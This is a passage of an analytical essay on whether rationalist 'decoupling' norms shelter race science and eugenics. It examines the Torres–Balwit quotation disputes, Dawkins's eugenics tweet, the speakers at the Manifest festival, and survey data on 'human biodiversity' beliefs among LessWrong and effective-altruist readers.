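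The genetic-fallacy objection therefore shows that "transhumanists are bigots" doesn't follow from "transhumanism came out of eugenics". It doesn't address what Bostrom, Alexander or anyone else has since written about intelligence and race, so defenders have to answer that part of the case by arguing about the texts.

### Quotations in context

Balwit was answering two essays against longtermism that Torres had published in the magazines Aeon and Current Affairs. She argued that Torres had made quotations in them surprising by cutting the surrounding text. Torres replied on LessWrong with *A Harmful Idea*, reprinting about half of Balwit's article and commenting on it paragraph by paragraph.

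One of Balwit's examples is Bostrom's remark that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. The sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Balwit says that Bostrom was exploring what follows from their view and does not hold it himself. Torres answered that they were criticising the view, whoever holds it, and that Singer discusses "Bostrom's view" in the same way. That answer is good enough for a critic who says the argument has terrible implications. But a reader of a magazine essay would naturally take the quotation as Bostrom's own advice, and including the words "For standard utilitarians" would have prevented that.

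Balwit's second example is weaker. Bostrom once described a disaster from which civilisation could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, which Torres left out, he suggested that perhaps people should regard both this and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The line shows that he was not dismissing massacres. But Torres replied that it plays almost no part in Bostrom's thinking, and pointed to another passage, which Singer had also criticised, where Bostrom warned against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects" when reducing existential risk could do far more good. The omitted line changes Bostrom's tone but not his advice about where to send money.

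Balwit called Torres's use of Beckstead's thesis "particularly egregious". Torres had taken from its 198 pages the three sentences that favour saving lives in rich countries, other things being equal. Balwit explained that Beckstead was asking which rescue would do more for future generations, not ranking the worth of the people. She added that other things are not equal, since money goes further in poor countries, and that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a student.

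Torres was glad to hear about the donations but thought them irrelevant. They argued that a theory which implies that babies should die is wrong even if circumstances happen to keep its followers from killing any, and that the same is true of a theory that favours the rich in principle, even if it favours the poor in practice. They also said that the passage follows directly from the argument of the thesis, so the fact that the thesis has 197 other pages is no defence.

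Here the two sides reverse their usual approaches. Balwit, on the side usually associated with decoupling, wants people to read a sentence in light of its author's life and the rest of his book, while Torres wants to judge it on what it asserts. Davis objects to the whole distinction, arguing that everyone considers some context and that people disagree about which context is relevant. That account fits this exchange better than Nerst's two types do.

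Part of the anger was over the term "white supremacy." Torres had written in Current Affairs that someone could use Beckstead's lines to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. A reader commenting under *A Harmful Idea* predicted that people would misunderstand each other, because one side hears a comparison with the Ku Klux Klan and the other means that an arrangement keeps an unjust system going. The reader noted that limits on immigration could also count as white supremacist in the second sense, because they benefit citizens who are on average whiter than the people kept out.

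Balwit's correction most relevant to eugenics concerns Ord's remark about keeping humanity as it is, which Torres sets beside Huxley. Ord wrote about *forever* preserving humanity in its present form, and Bostrom wrote about the "permanent foreclosure" of transformative change. Balwit thinks both want to leave the choice to later generations, who might decide to stay as they are. She adds that transhumanism is a fringe view among the longtermists she knows.

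Torres answers by citing Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, which covered any failure to create a posthuman civilisation. They imagine a world that gives up dangerous technology and lives in small green communities until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Everybody there is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunset, yet Bostrom's definition would count this as an existential catastrophe. A definition that counts one of the options as a catastrophe does not leave the choice open, so Torres seems right about early Bostrom. The objection applies less clearly to Ord.

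Haydn Belfield had taken roughly that position nine months before Balwit, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was replying to an earlier short book by Torres. He thought that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but that newer longtermists, above all Ord, had rebuilt the theory so that the criticisms no longer applied. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, and proposes a "Long Reflection" in which people would work out what to do with that potential before enhancing themselves or settling much of space. If they then chose never to become posthuman, Belfield says, longtermists would not have to see it as a loss. Torres considers the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they have come across.

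Belfield responds similarly to Torres's attack on the claim that lowering the risk of extinction from 0.001% to 0.0001% is morally equal to saving thousands of people alive today. Belfield agrees that early Bostrom argued in this very counterintuitive way, but replies that the real figures are probably much larger. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as strict arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10%. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, and a policy cuts Ord's one-in-six risk by a hundredth. The chance of everyone dying falls by about 0.17 percentage points, which among eight billion people is equivalent to saving some 13 million. If Ord's estimate is right and the policy works, the case for it doesn't require counting digital people in the far future.

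Torres does not accept that the newer writers escape the critique. *A Harmful Idea* names Ord, MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves as targets alongside Bostrom, and points out that Greaves and MacAskill also use an enormous figure, 10^45 future digital people. Torres says that most of their case for longtermism draws on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better. Balwit notes that Greaves and MacAskill go on to ask what follows without that assumption. *Remarks about longtermism* describes what Torres was attacking as a "central dogma", that nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's potential, and Torres has always distinguished this from caring about future people. Belfield shows that someone can be a longtermist without the dogma, but he does not say how many influential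 longtermists actually do without it.

Belfield thought the accusation about race ironic. He sees longtermism as a campaign on behalf of the powerless, because future people have no vote or voice and the living push burdens onto them. Torres replies that merely possible people, unlike the poor, cannot starve or be afraid, and that effective altruists have been shifting their attention from the poor to possible people. Extinction would also kill the poor. Belfield's post does not discuss dysgenics or IQ, and neither does most of this exchange, so his concession about Bostrom should not be read as a concession about eugenics.

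### "Possible" and "good"

Rationalists who defend decoupling usually argue that it helps people find things out. Leong asked only that some places keep it. The clearest test of that position came from outside the movement and concerned eugenics itself.

In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that it is one thing to deplore eugenics on moral or political grounds and another to conclude that it wouldn't work. He wrote that it works for cows, horses, pigs, dogs and roses, and asked why it wouldn't work for humans. After an outcry he added that he deplored the idea of a eugenic policy. The science journalist Tom Chivers, who had written a book about the rationalists, defended him in the online magazine UnHerd. Chivers argued that a person can believe "eugenics is possible" and reject "eugenics is good". He used Nerst's distinction between high and low decouplers to explain the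 anger. Low decouplers took Dawkins to be suggesting that eugenics is good, while high decouplers thought he had ruled that claim out.

Chivers is right that whether eugenics would work is a separate question from whether it is wrong, and the distinction is useful to opponents of eugenics. People who oppose it only because they think it would fail have no objection left if someone shows that it would succeed, so it is safer to argue that eugenics would be wrong even if it worked.

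The problem is the word "works", because saying that breeding works for dogs means that breeders got what they wanted. They succeeded in giving pugs flat faces, and many pugs struggle to breathe. In the human case, people would first ask who gets to choose the traits. Dawkins's factual claim therefore contained a value judgement, and a disclaimer was not enough to separate the two. He also posted while British newspapers were reporting on a government adviser's past remarks about eugenics, so readers could reasonably ask why he was making the point that week. The Oxford philosopher Rebecca Brown has used the quarrel to examine decoupling. Higher-order evidence is relevant to the dispute, since a speaker's timing can be evidence of how carefully he has weighed a question, though not of whether selective breeding would change human beings.

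Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a passage very like Dawkins's tweet. In a chapter on how greater-than-human intelligence might come about, he says that selective breeding could in principle produce it. He then sets breeding aside because a large programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and take many generations, and biotechnology would overtake it. He was forecasting what could happen, though critics sometimes speak as if he had recommended breeding people. Decoupling explains why he wrote the passage this way and why people find it chilling, since a reader with contextualising habits may notice that he lists morality, next to politics, among the things that would slow the programme down.

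Brennan gives the broadest defence of decoupling. Brennan suspects that Torres's objection to Yudkowsky's choice between torture and specks of dust is really an objection to academic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant cases. Philosophers argue both sides of whether someone in a burning building should save one child or ten embryos to find out where intuitions and principles conflict, and nobody assumes they want such a case to happen. Brennan also points out that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these particular thought experiments.

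But Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists act on some of their conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger", whereas studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that professional ethicists mostly ignore theirs outside the classroom. Torres makes the same point more forcefully, arguing that the study of existential risk has always aimed to change the world and that its ideas have reached people as powerful as Elon Musk, so its scholars cannot ask for the leeway given to a seminar discussion.

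Effective altruists rely on a safeguard they call "getting off the crazy train", which means declining to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan defends this on the ground that human reason is fallible, so an argument that seems to justify genocide is far more likely to be mistaken than correct. That is a sound reason to let horror at a conclusion count against the argument for it, which Torres accuses rationalists of refusing to do. Brennan concedes that nobody has found a principled place to get off, and that people change the subject when asked how they chose theirs.

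## Does decoupling shelter race science? The points in dispute and the evidence

Torres and Gebru quote a small number of prominent people. Quotations from Bostrom or Alexander can't show how many others agree with them, how many disagree but tolerate their views, or whether decoupling is the reason. Better evidence comes from a festival in Berkeley, surveys of blog readers, and the arguments among effective altruists after Bostrom's apology. Nobody collected this evidence to test a theory about decoupling, so it all needs interpreting.

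### How common are race-science views, and how accepted?

In June 2024 the company Manifold and the nonprofit Manifund held Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The venue, Lighthaven, belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. According to a hostile reply in Quillette (2024), Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the *Guardian* soon afterwards that Bankman-Fried had funded Lightcone, that the money had gone towards buying Lighthaven, and that "TESCREAL" conferences there had given a platform to racists and eugenicists. Habryka denied that Bankman-Fried's company had paid for any of the venue.

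In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee wrote that the *Guardian* article was flawed but its "core claim" was true. The attendee counted eight special guests across Manifest and LessOnline, a related event held shortly before it, as part of the eugenics or "human biodiversity" camp. The eight did not include Alexander or the physicist Steve Hsu, who seemed to the attendee merely sympathetic to some of these beliefs. The attendee mostly had a great time and would probably go again.

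Austin Chen, who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, answered in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). He listed the 57 featured speakers and argued that most of them, and most of the sessions, were not controversial. He also said that Manifest was mostly not an effective altruism event. No EA funder had sponsored it, and he guessed that 15 to 25% of attendees would call themselves effective altruists.

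An EA Forum commenter then counted four sessions on Saturday's schedule about eugenics or something close to it. They had 279 sign-ups in total, and each ranked first or second in its time slot. Another attendee replied that these were only 4% of Manifest's roughly 7,000 sign-ups. The first commenter objected that many of the 7,000 were for dinners and parties, and that a small share can still be noticeable, as most parents would notice fifty uses of a swear word in a two-hour film even though they take up less than 1% of it.

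These figures measure interest in eugenics better than they measure interest in race science. Chen had invited the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly because of a talk on screening embryos, and Simone and Malcolm Collins partly because Chen shares their wish for people to have more children. Someone could attend both sessions and still reject the genetic claims about race.

The later guest lists are better evidence of what the organisers accept. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises effective altruism on his blog Reflective Altruism, has listed the contested speakers at each Manifest. In 2023 the organisers invited Richard Hanania, a political writer who once wrote under a pseudonym for white-supremacist outlets and has since disowned that work. After protests they turned his talk into a book signing. He was a special guest in 2024 and spoke in 2025. In 2026 the speakers included Hsu, the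 genetics writer Razib Khan and Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about IQ. The organisers had therefore heard the complaint for three years and kept inviting contested speakers. That is toleration in Torres's sense, but it does not show that they accept everything those speakers believe, and it concerns the organisers of only one festival.

In a 2020 survey, Alexander asked his blog's readers to rate their opinion of "human biodiversity", which he defined as the belief that "races differ genetically in socially relevant ways", from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). About 30% of respondents chose 4 or 5. Sempere (2023), in *Prevalence of belief in “human biodiversity” amongst self-reported EA respondents*, looked at the 993 who identified as effective altruists. Of these, 175 chose 4 and 57 chose 5, while 401 chose 1 or 2, though only 174 of those chose 1. The published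 counts add up to only 943, including 22 blanks, so the favourable share is 23% or 25%, depending on the denominator.

Effective altruists who read Alexander's blog may not resemble those who don't. Sempere also thought the wording inflated agreement, because "biodiversity" sounds pleasant and the definition is mild. A respondent could choose 4 while thinking of inherited diseases. Sempere calculated an average credence of 40% from the answers, but warned against taking the figure seriously. It depends on counting everyone who chose 3 as giving the claim a 50% probability, when some may have had no opinion.

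The *2014 Survey Results* from LessWrong give a mean of 2.93 on the same scale, from 1,321 answers among 1,503 respondents. The middle half of the answers ran from 2 to 4. Readers were divided and on average close to neutral, while their mean ratings of feminism and immigration were 3.67 and 4. These figures show that more than a few respondents held favourable views, but that such views were not the community's consensus. Neither survey has a comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether rationalists are unusual among people of similar age, education and politics.

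Thorstad's "Human biodiversity" series on Reflective Altruism examines particular writers and institutions instead. For the part on Alexander, he asked whether the leaked email was genuine. Alexander declined to comment, and Thorstad could find no denial from anyone. He also credited Alexander with a long 2013 rebuttal of neoreaction, an anti-democratic far-right movement. EA Forum readers found a weaker passage, in which Thorstad took seriously a list of imaginary government appointments that put Charles Murray in charge of welfare. They disagreed about how much of a joke the list was. One reader pointed out that Alexander had later given "moderate probability" to some human-biodiversity claims in a public book review. The series is good evidence that an influential rationalist took these claims seriously, but it doesn't show how many of his readers did.

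All this evidence is about rationalists and effective altruists, not AI safety researchers. Only 42 people in the LessWrong survey worked in AI, and the results don't show their answers separately. Several of Manifest's speakers work on AI risk, but appearing on the same programme as Hanania isn't evidence that they agree with him.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community in a paper that *First Monday* published in April 2024, the same month as Torres and Gebru's. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. This supports Torres and Gebru's claim that the movements shaped AI safety, and suggests how habits of argument might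 spread from one to the other. But Ahmed and colleagues did not measure beliefs about race, so their study doesn't show that the blog-reader figures apply to the staff of AI companies.

To settle how common these views are, a survey would need separate random samples of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers, and a comparison group of similar people outside these communities. It would ask everyone in plain words whether genes explain racial gaps in average IQ. It would also have to ask what respondents would do if a colleague said that genes explain the gaps, because a community can contain very few believers and still make them comfortable.

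### Is decoupling the cause?

People on the EA Forum proposed most of the competing explanations in January 2023, while arguing about Bostrom. One commenter, who has Asperger's, described a "trait war" between high and low decouplers and feared that effective altruists would drive away the blunt, systematic people who had built the movement. Another blamed EA's overlap with the rationalists, saying that "normie EAs" saw glaring problems with Bostrom's statement, whereas "rationalist-EAs" wanted to debate race and IQ or thought the matter too minor to discuss.

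The second commenter added that people on LessWrong were either avoiding the topic or censoring it. A LessWrong user denied the censorship and guessed that most people there thought the subject was unproductive and likely to make everyone reason worse. Others said LessWrong rarely discusses personalities. The second commenter withdrew the word "censored" but still found the silence strange, given how prominent Bostrom was.

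The silence on LessWrong fits poorly with the theory that decoupling norms encourage talk about race. Those norms are supposed to be strongest on LessWrong, yet the long argument took place elsewhere.

The reaction to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* (2023) fits the theory better. The organisation appealed to its mission of building "an inclusive and welcoming community", as a contextualiser would. One anonymous commenter thought Bostrom owed a fuller apology but objected that the statement implied he valued black people less, which he had never said. Another felt tempted to tell people that the organisation "clearly does not have truth/integrity as its primary value". If an organisation loses some of its supporters' trust by condemning a racist email, others may hesitate to do the same. Decoupling could shelter race science in this way without persuading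 anybody that it is true.

But separating claims also gave people grounds to criticise Bostrom. One self-described high decoupler faulted him for never taking back his remark that he liked the offensive sentence. The anonymous commenter quoted a 1996 report by an American Psychological Association task force, which found a gap of about 15 points between the average IQ scores of black and white Americans. The task force found little direct evidence for cultural explanations and none for a genetic one. Another commenter said that the gap in scores is a real finding and that attributing it to genes is the offensive part. People who promote race science benefit when listeners treat these two claims as one. A strict decoupler should be especially quick to notice that evidence for the gap is not evidence about its cause.

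The communities may also attract people who already hold these views. In the 2014 LessWrong survey, people who rated human biodiversity highly tended to rate feminism and social justice low, with correlations of -0.36 and -0.34. They also tended to be less supportive of a higher minimum wage (-0.26), immigration (-0.26) and higher taxes (-0.25). These correlations are moderate, but they are the largest in the survey's published results for human biodiversity. The published list includes correlations as small as about 0.1, but none between human biodiversity and karma (the points users earn from other people's votes) or distinctive LessWrong beliefs such as confidence in cryonics.

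If taking part in rationalist discussion made people favour race science, the most active users might favour it more than others. This is a crude test because half the respondents had no karma and nobody measured decoupling. Still, the respondents' views seem to reflect ordinary politics more than something they learned on LessWrong.

Business and friendship explain many of the invitations to Manifest. Hanania had run a forecasting competition with Manifold and had written to American regulators to defend another prediction market. Chen's co-founder invited Hsu and Khan. Chen knew less about their work but had enjoyed meeting them. He found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and would not have invited him based on those alone. He cared more about whether speakers had something to add than whether they had anything discreditable in their past.

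Chen thought of these particular people because of ties like these, and decoupling let him invite them despite what he knew about them. An organiser who refused to separate Hanania's forecasting from his writing on race would have had the same business reasons to invite him but would not have done so.

The hosts' choices affect who attends. One professional forecaster wrote that he would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest but stayed away because of the people with "edgy" opinions. A black attendee nearly stayed away too. At the event, they walked past a conversation where somebody was asking Hanania why minorities do badly in so many fields, which "did not feel great", but they also had friendly talks with some of the provocative guests. The attendee asked other readers not to treat people's alarm at such speakers as a lack of curiosity.

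Austin Chen had worried about what he called "evaporative cooling", in which too many edgy guests put reasonable people off coming and leave a more extreme crowd behind. He had tried to balance the list with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". When a speaker withdrew over Hanania, Chen (2023) urged the speaker to come and argue, writing, "Imagine if the only speakers in attendance were those who agreed with Hanania!" His warning was fair, but attending is also hardest for the people with the most reason to object.

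So decoupling and selection may both play a part. When people are expected to hear claims about their own group calmly, some find it much harder than others, and those who find it too hard leave. The proportion who are comfortable with race science can then rise without anyone changing their mind. People can also exploit the decoupling norm. A former regular in Alexander's online circle remembered a commenter with an openly antisemitic username explaining how the far right could recruit rationalists. The former regular thought the other readers were too proud of their decoupling to see that such people might be arguing in bad faith. This is one person's recollection, but it describes how decoupling might shelter race science more precisely than Torres and Gebru do.

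Moderators could limit this, and some already exclude people for other reasons. Manifest had a list of people it barred for past misconduct in the rationalist and EA communities. EA Forum users downvoted most of what the Collinses posted about raising birth rates. Votes are a poor guide to opinion about Bostrom, though, because both his critics and his defenders complained of being downvoted.

Much of the evidence against these communities concerns things people said in private, which is strange if the problem is a norm of open discussion. Alexander begged his correspondent to tell no one, and Bostrom recommended a different style for outsiders. The pseudonymous reviewer of Manifest describes people who told newcomers they were interested in "demographics" and watched the response before going further. They would not have needed this code word if everyone present had judged claims only on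 whether they were true.

A defender can reply that the outside world's contextualising norms cause the secrecy, since people hide opinions that could get them fired. That is plausible, though critics of rationalists can be afraid too. The reviewer used a pseudonym in case criticism spoiled future dealings with rationalists. Even so, the best argument for decoupling is that open criticism exposes false claims, and this argument doesn't apply to claims that people share only with trusted friends. Discretion and loyalty protect those claims, and many communities have both without any theory of decoupling.

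A good test would follow newcomers to the rationalist community for several years, measuring their politics, willingness to decouple and beliefs about race when they join and again later. If the beliefs change most among people who adopt decoupling norms, that would support Torres and Gebru's critique. If newcomers already hold these beliefs, or if the beliefs become more common only because people who don't share them leave, the cause is selection. It would also help to survey mathematicians and academic philosophers, whose work requires them to separate claims. If they are no more sympathetic to race science than other academics, decoupling alone can't produce that sympathy.

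### Is the split really decoupling against context?

When Thorstad's piece on Alexander appeared on the EA Forum, one reader defended Alexander as a decoupler would, objecting that Thorstad had quoted shocking opinions without giving facts to show that they were false. Another defended Alexander by appealing to context, objecting that Thorstad had relied on a private email without knowing the circumstances around it. Bostrom's defenders also appealed to context, citing the 26 years that had passed, his apology within a day of sending the email, and what psychologists believed in 1996. His critics cited the history of such claims and the people who had to read them.

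Everyone in this dispute relies on context, as in Balwit's dispute with Torres over quotations. This supports Davis's argument about relevance, though people also tend to consider context relevant when it helps their friends.

Davis explains relevance through what a statement implies. A reader of the post objected that this covers only part of what contextualisers care about. Even if a speaker implies nothing about stereotypes, prejudiced listeners may still draw the conclusion, or other people may later use the statement to justify something. Clarifying what the speaker meant solves neither problem. The objection seems right, and it preserves part of Leong's distinction, because two people can agree on what a sentence means and still disagree about whether the speaker must answer for what others do with it.

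Tabarrok's *A High Decoupling Failure* shows that ignoring such effects can also be a factual mistake. His example is medically assisted dying. A high decoupler imagines two worlds that differ only in whether it is legal. If people's preferences stay fixed, an extra option can't make anybody worse off, so the world where assisted dying is legal is better. But in a democracy nobody can change the law without a campaign, and a campaign changes what people think about suicide. That cultural effect could be much larger than the legal one. If so, low decouplers, who refuse to separate the law from the attitudes that come with it, predict politics more accurately.

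Tabarrok does not discuss race, and he still thinks high decoupling is right "far more often than not". His argument applies most easily to proposals, such as cash bonuses for the right sort of parents, because campaigning for the bonuses would spread ideas about which parents are the right sort. It is less useful against a bare claim about genes, because it can show that publicising the claim may have bad effects but not that the claim is wrong.

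He also asserts that decoupling has nothing to do with being on the left or right, and a reader asked how anyone knew that. If he is correct, decoupling can't explain why opinions about human biodiversity on LessWrong followed political lines.

In the comments under *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, Ben Millwood argued that a claim that black people are less intelligent is a problem because it is about some of the people in the room and may threaten their right to be taken seriously there, not because it is controversial. He said people can argue fiercely about nuclear power or quantum mechanics without anyone minding. Another commenter replied that any belief will put somebody off. An anti-nuclear activist, the commenter said, might refuse to attend a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker, but asking for the speaker's removal would be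 an attempt to control others.

Participants in the thread then invented a case to get away from the dispute over context. Alice believes that people called Bob have no moral standing, but she obeys the law and promises to be polite to Bob at the conference. The question was whether the organisers should let her speak. The dispute resumed within a few comments, when one participant said that the example left out what mattered, because nobody has ever enslaved people for being called Bob. He wanted to add a history in which others had used Alice's belief to deny Bobs their rights. His opponent replied that adding real history would only restart the original argument.

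Millwood's distinction explains the cases better than "decoupling" does. Effective altruists and rationalists who object to Hanania are often happy to discuss torture and dust specks, or whether insects suffer, with little context. They have the skill of decoupling and accept it as a norm for most subjects, but not when the subject is a group of people, some of them present, whose standing others have long denied.

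Researchers could test this by giving the same people unwelcome statistics about several groups, including their own, and asking each time whether the speaker should have added a disclaimer. Consistent decouplers would never want one, even when the figures were about rationalists, and consistent contextualisers would always want one. If most people want a disclaimer only when the figures concern their own side, Davis is closer to the truth than Nerst. If they want one mainly when the group has a history of persecution, whichever side they are on, Millwood has found what divides them.
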